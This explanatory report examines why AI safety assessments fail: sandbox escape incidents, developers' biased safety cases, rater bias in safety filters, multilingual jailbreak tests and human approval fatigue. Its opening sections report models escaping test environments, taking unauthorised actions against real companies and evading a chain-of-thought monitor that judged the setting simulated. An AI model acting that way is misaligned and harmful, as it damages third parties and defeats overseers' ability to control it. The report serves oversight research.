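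*Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* (Simmons, 2026) reports that many security specialists saw weak operational controls as the bigger problem. CyberScoop's *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* mentions similar criticism of the companies' sandbox designs. Irregular accepts that its checks failed. It doubts that the attacks on the company with the matching name reveal much about any particular model, because that company's website was so poorly protected. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and urged federal standards for testing.

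Both explanations can be true, because an accident of this kind needs both an open connection and a model that misuses it. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened in a properly isolated environment. But an open connection did not usually lead to an attack. In the vast majority of Irregular's runs, the models stayed inside the exercise, and Gemini stopped when it recognised real companies.

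The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet during one of its own tests, and the model took unauthorised actions there. The institute had granted this access deliberately, so closing connections left open by accident would not have prevented those actions.

The explanations lead to different precautions. If the setting is at fault, testers should check the isolation before each run, add a second barrier and monitor the network. These measures work for any model, and an engineer can confirm directly that a connection is closed. If the model is at fault, developers need to train it to stop when it is unsure whether a target is permitted, and then test whether it does.

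Anthropic's tests before release had shown no sign of behaviour this serious. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 scenario that Anthropic built later, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. Developers also cannot count on monitors to catch what tests miss. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads the chain of thought after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it classified the environment as simulated based on the model's reasoning. A separate monitor that blocks actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour.

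In the cases at Irregular, closing the connection was the easier and more reliable fix, and the specialists were right to put it first. It would not have been enough at OpenAI, where the direct connection was closed and the agents found another way out. As models get better at finding unknown flaws, safety will depend more on how they behave once they are outside.

### Anthropic's two leaks in March 2026

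Configuration mistakes also expose secrets when no model is involved. In March 2026, Anthropic had two such leaks within a week and attributed both to human error.

The first leak came from the content management system for Anthropic's website. A setting left unpublished files open to anybody who knew where to look, including a draft announcement of Claude Mythos, a model the company had not yet made public. The leak revealed the model's name and Anthropic's view of its abilities and risks, but did not give anyone access to the model or its weights. Keeping files private by default would have made this leak much less likely.

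In the second leak, Anthropic released an update to Claude Code, its programming tool, that included a file anyone could use to reconstruct the tool's source code. The code showed how the tool instructs Claude and asks for permission to act, along with features Anthropic had not announced. It did not contain Claude's weights, and Anthropic said the leak exposed no customer data or passwords. The company withdrew the release, but other people had already copied the code, so anyone can still search it for weaknesses in the tool's permission checks.

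## Why might developers judge their own systems safer than they are?

A developer can configure every sandbox correctly and still release a dangerous model because its staff misjudged the evidence. The people who decide whether a model is safe enough usually work for the company that made it, and most of them hope it is. That hope can distort their assessment even if nobody lies, because assessing a model takes many small decisions with no obviously right answer. If most of those decisions favor the same conclusion, the final verdict can be badly wrong.

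### How a safety case works

A safety case starts with a main claim and breaks it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a case about hacking, whose top claim is "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Two narrower claims support it: that the model, even without safeguards, would not help attackers who use conventional methods, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. Test results are the evidence for the lowest-level claims. This is an *inability* argument, because it depends on what the model can't do. The developer of a more capable model has to argue instead that safeguards would contain it or that it is trustworthy.

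A safety case covers only the threats its writers thought to list. In its section on misaligned models, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers eight pathways to catastrophe, such as a model undermining safety research or copying itself out of the company. One of the section's claims is "Threat modeling is sufficient", but Mowshowitz disagrees in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He argues that a company's success against eight threats it prepared for is little evidence of how it would cope with a ninth. He also points out that the section leaves out sloppy code and honest mistakes by models, although much of the damage OpenAI's agents did in July was incidental to what they were trying to do.

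Developers also choose the tests and decide how hard to push the model to show a dangerous ability. Suppose a model can complete a certain attack in 2% of attempts. A team that lets it try ten times has only an 18% chance of seeing it succeed, while a team that allows 200 attempts has a 98% chance. Better tools or extra training might raise the success rate further. If the first team saw no successes and argued that the model was incapable of the attack, the argument would not hold for an attacker willing to keep trying.

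Somebody must then set the level of danger that would block a release and decide when the team has looked hard enough for it. Engineering standards for aircraft software and car electronics specify how much checking a given risk requires. Barrett and colleagues note that no such standard exists for the most advanced AI, so each developer decides for itself.

Small doubts about each part of a case also add up to a larger doubt about the whole. Barrett and colleagues took a seven-component fragment of the hacking case and found that 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each component. A writer who was 95% sure of each component should be only about 70% sure of the whole (0.95⁷). The calculation assumes that the components are independent and that the case needs all of them. A case with several separate arguments for the same claim could justify more confidence.

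### Five ways to misjudge the evidence

*Motivated reasoning* means weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one already wants. The format of a safety case encourages it, because the writers start with the conclusion that the system is safe and their job is to support it. Barristers also argue for a conclusion set in advance, but they face an opponent. Barrett and colleagues regard blind spots as inevitable when developers assess their own systems.

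A person's role can distort their judgement. In a 1995 study, Linda Babcock and colleagues gave pairs of people the same evidence from a lawsuit and asked them to negotiate a settlement. When people learned which side they represented before reading the evidence, 28% of the pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. Knowing their side had apparently changed how they read the evidence.

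Anthropic's account of its hacking incidents may be an example from AI. The company wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company later backed away from this explanation, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed it could have handled the matter better. The explanation had some basis, since the misconfiguration was real, but it was also the one that reflected best on the company's model, Claude.

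*Confirmation bias* is the tendency to look for evidence that fits one's existing beliefs and to accept it more readily. Testers are prone to it when they recheck only surprising results. Suppose a test detects a dangerous model 80% of the time and misses it 20% of the time. If the team accepts every reassuring result but reruns every alarming one and believes the second result, it will miss the model 36% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2). Each rerun is easy to justify because AI tests often have bugs. To avoid this bias, the team would need to rerun reassuring results just as often.

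In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to argue that its models were far from automating research. METR (2026) found that the report's summary of the results counted one missing answer as a negative. This may have been an ordinary slip, but people seldom recheck figures that support their views, so reassuring errors tend to last longer.

*Overconfidence* means being surer than one's record justifies. Anthropic argued in August, in Mowshowitz's paraphrase, that it would notice if its models were misbehaving badly, because it monitors records of what they do. He replied that Anthropic had failed to notice its models breaking into real systems until events at OpenAI prompted a search. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in the company's safeguards that lasted from May 2025 until April 2026, and was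 about nine months old when Anthropic assessed its risks in February 2026.

*Anchoring* is the tendency to adjust too little from a starting number when things change. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up either, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; "RSI" is recursive self-improvement, AI that improves AI). METR later estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. Anchoring on the slower past would explain the low forecasts, but so would a lack of inside information.

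*Groupthink* occurs when members of a close group keep their doubts to themselves, or stop having them, because everyone else seems to agree. It is hard to document at AI developers, whose meetings are private, but the conditions for it exist. Amodei has long argued that Anthropic can raise safety standards across the industry far more effectively if it stays at the frontier. Staff who join because they believe this share a reason to think that delaying a model would harm safety. A colleague who wants a delay has to question the company's strategy as well as the model's test results.

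### What benchmark developers think of their own tests

Safety cases often draw on *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of prompts or tasks with a scoring method. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks on subjects such as mental health, bias and toxic language. Four worked in industry and one in academia. The interviews took place between November 2025 and January 2026 and lasted about an hour each.

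The interviewees wanted benchmarks to measure progress, compare models and hold developers to account. But those in industry did not use published benchmarks in their own safety evaluations, relying instead on attempts to provoke bad behaviour, records of what users did, and users' feedback. One interviewee thought companies often publicised safety benchmarks as part of a public relations campaign, and another worried that the scores gave developers "a false sense" of safety.

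They also knew that benchmarks become less reliable once they are public, because models may train on the prompts and learn to pass without becoming any safer. One interviewee gave each of his datasets an expiry date and updated it regularly. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to, mostly because updating was expensive and they saw little reward in it. Some didn't know whether anybody used their work.

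The study interviewed only five people, recruited through the researchers' contacts and social media, so it can't show how common these views are. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that interviewees may have wanted to appear competent. That would probably make people defend their benchmarks, so their scepticism is more believable than praise would have been. A manager who sees only a high score in a safety case would not learn about these doubts. The internal tests that the interviewees preferred may be better, but companies rarely share them, so outsiders can't tell.

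### The dispute over Anthropic's August 2026 report

The best-documented disagreement between a developer and an outside evaluator over such a judgement is about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. If models help to build their successors, new dangers could arrive faster than people can prepare for them. Anthropic's safety policy therefore sets a threshold for this speed-up. As Cotra (2026) summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and if it is plausible that AI, rather than extra computing power or some other input, caused the increase.

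METR had already criticised this part of the February report. It thought the staff survey was too small and too coarsely worded to provide much evidence about risk, and that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* took account of corrections METR expected Anthropic to make, but kept both criticisms.

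In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company also warned that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, according to SiliconANGLE.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate the factor for one of the company's leading indicators and got 1.97. METR thought it would have been more informative to describe this as about two than as below two.

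METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But it considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold at the time.

On the same day, METR released its own estimate, based on internal data and interviews with staff between August and October. It judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably accounted for most of the increase. Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

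Anthropic's position had changed since August. That week it said in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, argued that Anthropic had already met it.

A British parliamentary committee then asked about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions about the acceleration. Anthropic would not give the committee the redacted material either, White wrote, because it was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off. White did not defend the wording of the August report in the letter.

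METR had the stronger argument about the wording. The phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" matched Anthropic's central estimate of 1.97, but the method was too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The policy also counts acceleration that the company expects, so a rising estimate just below the threshold should have raised the question of whether Anthropic had already met it.

It is less clear that motivated reasoning was to blame. A company has a reason not to announce that it has crossed its own danger threshold. But Anthropic was about to sell shares, and investors might have welcomed faster progress. Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down, and a higher figure would have strengthened his case. Anthropic's researchers may simply have doubted an indicator that looked too high.

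### How much a sponsor's interest can matter

There seems to be no good estimate of how far self-interest distorts AI safety assessments. Medicine has one for a similar problem, because companies and independent bodies both pay for trials of the same kinds of product. A 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues pooled evidence from 75 papers comparing studies sponsored by drug or device manufacturers with other studies. The manufacturer-sponsored studies reported favourable results for effectiveness 27% more often and favourable overall conclusions 34% more often. If 60 out of 100 independent studies found that a treatment worked, about 76 out of 100 manufacturer-sponsored studies would.

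The sponsored studies did no worse on most standard checks of method, such as whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random. So the difference probably came from choices those checks don't cover, such as comparing a new drug with a weak alternative or emphasising the outcomes that looked best. AI developers have similar freedom when they choose tests and thresholds. Part of the difference in the drug studies may be innocent, since companies may fund the treatments most likely to work.

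The percentages don't apply directly to AI. Drug companies often have to register a trial's plan in advance and submit detailed results to a regulator. AI developers have more freedom to change a test after seeing the results, so their bias could be larger. But they have also published many embarrassing findings about their own models, which a drug company would rarely do voluntarily.

### The case for trusting the developers

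Developers know things about their models that outsiders don't. METR could estimate the acceleration only because Anthropic gave it internal data. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at publicly released models could still argue that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed. Anthropic's private estimate in August, just under two, was also too low, but it was closer to METR's eventual figure than METR's own earlier expectations had been.

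Developers also have selfish reasons for caution, since a disaster could bring lawsuits, new laws and the loss of customers. Amodei has listed safety measures that he considers commercially costly to Anthropic, including very strict biology filters and a delay in releasing Mythos. Mowshowitz accepts that these measures cost the company a lot. In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", which a company bent on reassuring people would not have done.

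Outsiders' interests can also bias their judgement, since an organisation that exists to warn about AI may attract more attention and money when it finds danger, while an evaluator that wants to be invited back may go easy on a company. METR does not seem to have been reflexively alarmist, since it twice agreed that the risk from automated research was low or very low, even though it criticised Anthropic's argument for that conclusion. Anthropic had the right to veto *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but removed nothing from it.

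These are good reasons to listen to developers, but weaker reasons to let them judge safety alone. Drug companies also know their products best and face lawsuits when those products harm people, yet their studies still tend to produce results that favour the products. Liability is an even weaker restraint on the worst risks from AI, because no company could pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

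### Would a challenger inside the company help?

Barrett and colleagues recommend giving separate people, both inside and outside the company, the explicit job of finding flaws in a safety case. They call each doubt a *defeater* and suggest dealing first with those that are most likely to hold up, would most weaken the argument and are easiest to resolve. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) tried something close to this in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which Anthropic published with one review by two other staff members and another by METR.

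Even asking people to challenge their own views can help. In a later experiment on the same lawsuit, Babcock and colleagues asked some pairs of negotiators to list the weaknesses in their own side's case before bargaining. Only 4% of those pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. The negotiators had much less at stake than engineers with a release date, so the effect inside a company may be smaller.

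Structured methods for estimating probabilities deal with other biases. In the *Delphi method*, experts give separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Because they usually answer anonymously, they are less likely to follow the first number they hear or the most senior person. Barrett and colleagues tested a version in which language models replace the experts, so that others can repeat the exercise and inspect the reasoning. The repeated estimates can still all be wrong, because models trained on similar text may share the same errors and a person still chooses the questions and evidence they receive.

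Inside one company, someone who challenges a safety assessment could catch faulty logic, forgotten threats and miscounted surveys, and anonymous estimates could reduce anchoring and groupthink. Neither would remove an interest that all the staff have in common. If ten colleagues own company stock and want the same release to go ahead, averaging their risk estimates cancels errors in opposite directions but not the error they share.

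An internal challenger would be more effective if the manager responsible for the release did not decide the challenger's pay, and if the company published unresolved objections with the safety case. Setting the threshold, the number of tests and the rules for rerunning them before anyone sees a result would also help. None of these measures requires giving outsiders access to secrets. METR calculated its figure of 1.97 from numbers that Anthropic already had, so a colleague assigned to challenge the August report could have done the same calculation before publication.

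## Whose assumptions are built into safety training and filters?

A careful, unbiased team can still approve a dangerous model if the people who defined "harmful" overlooked some kind of harm. Their opinions shape a safeguard long before anyone decides whether a system is safe, because filters and safety training learn from examples that people have labelled. If the developer builds its tests from the same labels, the tests will miss the same harms as the filter.

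### From a written policy to a filter

A developer starts with a policy that describes what its models must not produce. Raters read exchanges between users and a model and mark each one safe or unsafe. Engineers usually combine the marks into a single label by majority vote, then train a filter to predict the label for new text. They can also use the labels to reward a model in training or to score it in a test.

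Raters often disagree, and *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three reasons. Some raters misunderstand the task or do it badly, for instance by judging the user's question instead of the reply. Sometimes the policy is unclear, as when a ban on "offensive language" doesn't specify whether a lesson may quote it. And some raters understand the policy but hold different values. A majority vote handles all three the same way, but errors call for better training and checking, unclear policies need better wording, and differing values require a deliberate decision about whose view to follow.

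### How a majority vote loses a warning

Suppose a company tells five raters to judge four chatbot replies and mark a reply unsafe if it could help one person hurt another. One of them, Rater E, used to work in a domestic violence shelter.

| The reply helps the user to | A | B | C | D | E | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| follow a partner's location in secret | safe | safe | safe | safe | **unsafe** | safe |
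| read a partner's messages "to rebuild trust" | safe | safe | **unsafe** | safe | **unsafe** | safe |
| take sole control of a couple's money | safe | safe | safe | safe | **unsafe** | safe |
| threaten a neighbour over a debt | **unsafe** | **unsafe** | **unsafe** | **unsafe** | **unsafe** | **unsafe** |

The final labels don't reflect E's warnings, so a filter trained on many examples like these will learn to treat spying on a partner as harmless. If the company checks its raters by comparing them with the majority, E will also look like the least reliable of the five, because A, B and D agree with the majority every time and E does so only one time in four.

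Hiring more raters from the same pool would make this worse. Larger panels are better at cancelling out careless errors, but they also outvote a consistent minority more reliably. If one person in five shares E's view, a random panel of five has about a 6% chance of having a majority who share it. For a panel of 25, the chance is below 0.1%.

### Dialect and misleading accuracy

The best-known case of raters' assumptions ending up in software concerns African American English, a dialect common among African Americans but not limited to them. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied two collections of tweets labelled by crowdworkers, one of about 25,000 and the other of about 100,000. In both, tweets in the dialect were much more likely to be labelled "offensive" or "abusive".

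The researchers trained a classifier on each collection. The first classifier flagged 46.3% of the dialect tweets that raters had not called offensive, compared with 9.0% of such tweets in English associated with white speakers. Yet its accuracy was higher on the dialect tweets, at 94.3% against 87.5%. Both results are possible only if raters had called at least 87% of the dialect tweets offensive, in which case a classifier can score well by labeling almost every tweet offensive. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the filter served speakers of the dialect best.

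The dialect tweets might really have been more offensive, so Sap and colleagues also ran an experiment. They showed the same 1,351 tweets to separate groups of workers and asked whether each could offend anyone. Workers given no extra information answered yes in 42.5% of their ratings of dialect tweets. The figure was 33.1% for workers told the dialect and 30.1% for those asked to consider the author's likely race. Some of the original labels therefore probably reflected ignorance of how speakers use the dialect. But three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

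Raters' beliefs can also make a filter miss abuse. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic. A filter trained on their labels would silence Black users and fail to protect them from abuse. Bias against the dialect has persisted in later tools. In *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024) still found it in most of the methods they tested.

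### What 104 raters made of the same conversations

Most labelling projects use three to five raters per example, too few to show whether one rater's disagreement is part of a pattern. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 people in the United States, roughly balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. Each rated the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The researchers discarded the work of 19 raters, some of whom had worked suspiciously fast or given every conversation the same label.

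In-house safety experts also labelled the conversations, and their labels differed from the crowd's majority vote in 34% of cases. In 30% the experts saw a danger that the majority did not, and in 4% only the majority saw one. A vote among a large and varied crowd would therefore have passed as safe about 105 conversations that specialists considered unsafe. The crowd was not necessarily wrong, since the experts also write the rating guidelines and may read them more strictly than the public would.

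Raters' backgrounds explain some of their disagreement about which conversations are unsafe. According to *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), younger raters were more likely to call a conversation unsafe. Ethnicity had no clear effect by itself, but it did in combination with gender. South Asian women were more likely than white raters to report a conversation as unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. If a company recruited "Asian women" as one group, these differences could cancel out, and the company could conclude that background made no difference.

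Raters also do not necessarily represent the views of the groups they belong to. *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of people who rate AI-generated images, distinguished harm to the rater from harm to others. Demographic groups differed in their ratings, but each group's pattern stayed similar whether or not an image showed part of the raters' own identity. It was unclear which "others" the raters had in mind.

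### Safeguards in other languages

Government AI safety bodies from eight countries and the European Union have tested whether safeguards work outside English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how they tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The testers translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime and intellectual property, along with attempts to trick the models into ignoring their rules. People fluent in each language then judged the replies.

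On average, one model replied acceptably 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. The models did slightly worse in most other languages than in English, though all languages came within roughly 10–15% of it. The models were weakest at resisting trickery, and in some languages a model handled only about half of these attempts acceptably. On privacy, however, English trailed the best language by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

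A third model graded the same replies, a method developers often use to save money. It disagreed with the human raters on 18.9% of the Japanese replies and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. The most common reason was that the grader accepted replies containing harmful help because they began with a warning. A developer relying on such a grader could miss the gap in protection entirely.

The translated prompts also kept legal assumptions from the originals. The Canadian team, which tested Cantonese, found that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested respect for copyright, because the copyright had expired in Canada.

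In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report a later exercise on fraud and leaks of private information by AI agents in nine languages. The overall pass rate was marginally higher in English, at about 40%, but only one of the two models did better in English. Each model had just 156 tasks per language. An agent could also fail by doing a harmless task badly, so the low scores partly reflect limited ability. Human raters sometimes disagreed about whether an agent's actions were harmful.

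*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) dates the two exercises to February and July 2025, which is old by the standards of AI, and found no later joint exercise that the institutes had published. The problem probably remains, since the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gave a similar warning in July 2026. Its *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) cites evidence that safety training can weaken outside English, particularly in languages with little training data ("CBRN" covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons). The size of the gap in today's leading models is unknown.

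### Two failures in one filter

A filter can miss harm aimed at a group, or it can block the group's harmless speech. Developers often measure these failures separately, which can make a bad filter look fair. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) measured both failures for five openly available systems in eleven languages. They used hateful statements without slurs or swearing, and harmless examples that resembled hate speech, such as posts that quoted an insult to condemn it.

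| System | Language | Harmless examples flagged | Hateful examples missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | English | 52.7% | 60.7% |
| Keyword list | Arabic | 4.3% | 100% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | English | 26.2% | 8.6% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% |
| PolyGuard | English | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| PolyGuard | Arabic | 69.0% | 15.9% |

Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard are language models trained to recognise harmful text. Qwen3Guard flagged harmless posts less often in Hindi than in English, but it missed more than three quarters of the hate in Hindi. PolyGuard made both errors more often in Arabic than in English, so changing how readily it flags text could reduce one error only by increasing the other.

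A larger model improved the detection of hateful content far more in some languages than in others. Sabadin and colleagues calculated how often a system would score a hateful example higher than a harmless one, where 50% is no better than guessing. Replacing a small version of Qwen3Guard with the larger one raised the average across nine languages from 65% to 81%. In Arabic it rose only from 55% to 59%, and in Hindi it stayed at 54%.

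If the true error rate were 10% in all ten languages, with 100 examples in each, the best and worst would still differ by about 9 points by chance. The difference between 8.6% and 77.1% is far too large to be chance. But the harmless examples were deliberately difficult, so ordinary posts should trigger fewer false alarms. The models were also built to judge requests to chatbots, not social media posts. Two of the three researchers work for a company that sells safety software, although they did not test its products.

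### How practitioners see their own biases

Some people who build AI systems recognise that their own assumptions affect those systems. For *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed data scientists, consultants, founders and other AI professionals in October 2025. One said that developers trust their models "because we build them", which makes faults harder to see. Another complained that an image generator kept producing the same kind of person even when the prompt asked for variety.

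Interviewees could not always correct the biases they recognised. One said that a bias was "not always actionable" even when they saw it, because the product still had to ship. Another said that ethical checks came second to delivery dates.

Malone-Gawu reports a sample of only nine people, although a table in the dissertation lists ten and one passage mentions eleven. All worked in the United States, and few held senior posts in governance or compliance. Malone-Gawu found them through professional networks and referrals, and people who volunteer for an interview about bias have probably thought about it more than their colleagues. The interviews also covered AI in general, so they are weak evidence about the teams that build safety filters for leading models.

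### Would more diverse raters help?

Many researchers want developers to recruit a more varied group of raters and publish the full spread of their answers. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that disagreement is often informative, and that a majority vote can mismeasure harm to the people most exposed to it. In the invented example, publishing the votes would at least have let an outsider notice E's three warnings.

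Recruiting a varied group of participants is hard, though. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) describes a project that was designed to capture differing values but recruited only in the United States and Germany and had too few conservatives, older adults and members of gender minorities.

Some disagreement is also error, which nobody should preserve for the sake of diversity. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully distinguish sincere beliefs from mistakes, even after discarding 19 raters. Oesterling and colleagues have built a tool that may help. It uses a rater's labels to work out a simple rule for what that rater treats as unsafe. E's rule might be that secretly monitoring a partner is unsafe, which would give the company a reason to ask E why. Random clicking should produce no sensible rule. The tool predicted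 labels with more than 80% accuracy when the raters were language models, which may be more consistent than people.

A filter has to either block a reply or let it through, so its developers must choose whose view to follow even if they know why raters disagree. They could block anything that a single rater calls unsafe. But if each of five raters independently flags 5% of harmless replies by mistake, that rule blocks about 23% of them (1 − 0.95⁵), and with 104 raters it would block almost all of them. Giving more weight to the people a harm affects is more promising, but somebody has to decide who they are. In the tests by Sabadin and colleagues, French-speaking raters called 55% of the supposedly harmless examples hateful, so the test's writers and its raters disagreed about what counted as harm.

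A vote among raters is easier to defend for judging what people find offensive than for judging what gets them hurt. Rater E, a shelter worker, differs from the other four mainly in knowing how abusers behave, and the company can check that knowledge with other shelter workers or against records of past cases. If the knowledge proves accurate, the company should change the policy and relabel the examples, regardless of how many raters voted "safe".

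## Why do human supervisors approve dangerous actions?

Even a well-made filter misses some dangerous actions, so many deployers also require a person to approve what an AI system is about to do. That person can refuse actions that other safeguards miss, but may approve them instead. In an experiment that Anthropic reported in August 2026, 86% of people approved a clearly dangerous command.

### Trusting the machine

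Automation bias leads people to make errors of commission, in which they follow a machine's wrong suggestion, and errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. An operator approving a coding model's commands can make both errors at once, because each request implies that the command is right and usually comes without a warning.

The bias often comes from good experience. If a model's last 200 commands were fine, the operator has some reason to expect the next one to be fine, and checking it takes time. People also go by appearances. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which users took fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy. Experienced programmers who supervised coding agents assumed an agent would do what its plan said, and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

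In *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) observed 14 programmers, half of them students, each working for an hour on their own or open-source projects. The researchers judged that bias affected 456 of the 808 actions that involved AI (56.4%) and 527 of the 1,205 that didn't (43.7%). When programmers used AI, the most common bias was a preference for quick results, followed by a preference for the AI's suggestions. One programmer pasted in a chatbot's code without reading it. When it failed, he did the same with another chatbot's code until something ran.

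These percentages depend on a broad definition of bias, which included treating the chatbot as a person by thanking it. Programmers later undid or discarded about 30% of the AI-related actions that the researchers labeled biased and about 29% of the others, so the label barely predicted which actions would be reversed. But this measure leaves out mistakes that the programmers never noticed, which matter most when a person is the safeguard.

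Employers can reduce automation bias or make it worse. *Summary of “AI Safety and Automation Bias”*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, draws on a comparison of the US Army's Patriot missile system with the Navy's AEGIS and concludes that an organisation's training and procedures can build the bias into how its staff use a system. Efforts to reduce the bias can work, but accidents remain possible, especially when operators are under stress.

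### Looking for something that is hardly ever there

People are also bad at watching for rare events. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about control rooms and cockpits, cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour.

Rarity makes people miss targets even when they examine every item. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched for a target. They missed it 7% of the time when it was present in half of the trials, and 30% of the time when it was present in 1% of them.

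*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on people's tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare, which also affects professional radiologists and airport screeners. The main change is that people want more evidence before they report a target. They can still tell targets from harmless items about as well as when targets are common.

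This change is partly reasonable. Suppose a reviewer feels uneasy about 80% of dangerous commands and 10% of safe ones. If half of all commands are dangerous, 89% of the commands that cause unease are dangerous. If only one command in 1,000 is dangerous, that share falls below 1%. A reviewer who always acted on the feeling would then stop about 125 safe commands for every dangerous one, so most people would learn to ignore it.

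In some of the studies that Caruso and colleagues discuss, people were more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, but only if they learned after each decision whether they had been right. Operators get similar feedback, because nothing seems to go wrong after nearly every approval.

### Asking too often

*Approval fatigue* is the decline in attention when a person has to approve one action after another. In the programming tool Claude Code, users approve 97% of requests for permission to act, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they do object when they have a whole plan to consider. Some of those rejections probably reflect users' preferences rather than any danger in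 the plan.

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer whose attention runs out. Software gives each of 125 coding actions a risk score and sends the riskier ones to the reviewer. The reviewer judges the first 25 perfectly, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further action, down to a minimum of 20%. When the software sent every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only 64% of the actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through.

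Turan acknowledges that more oversight made the simulated system less safe because he or she assumed that reviewers tire in this way. The simulation also assumes that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes. Saving a reviewer's attention helps much less if even a fresh reviewer misses most dangers.

Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as dangerous. Turan had three reviewers label the same 125 actions and measured their agreement with κ (kappa), a statistic that discounts agreement by chance:

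κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

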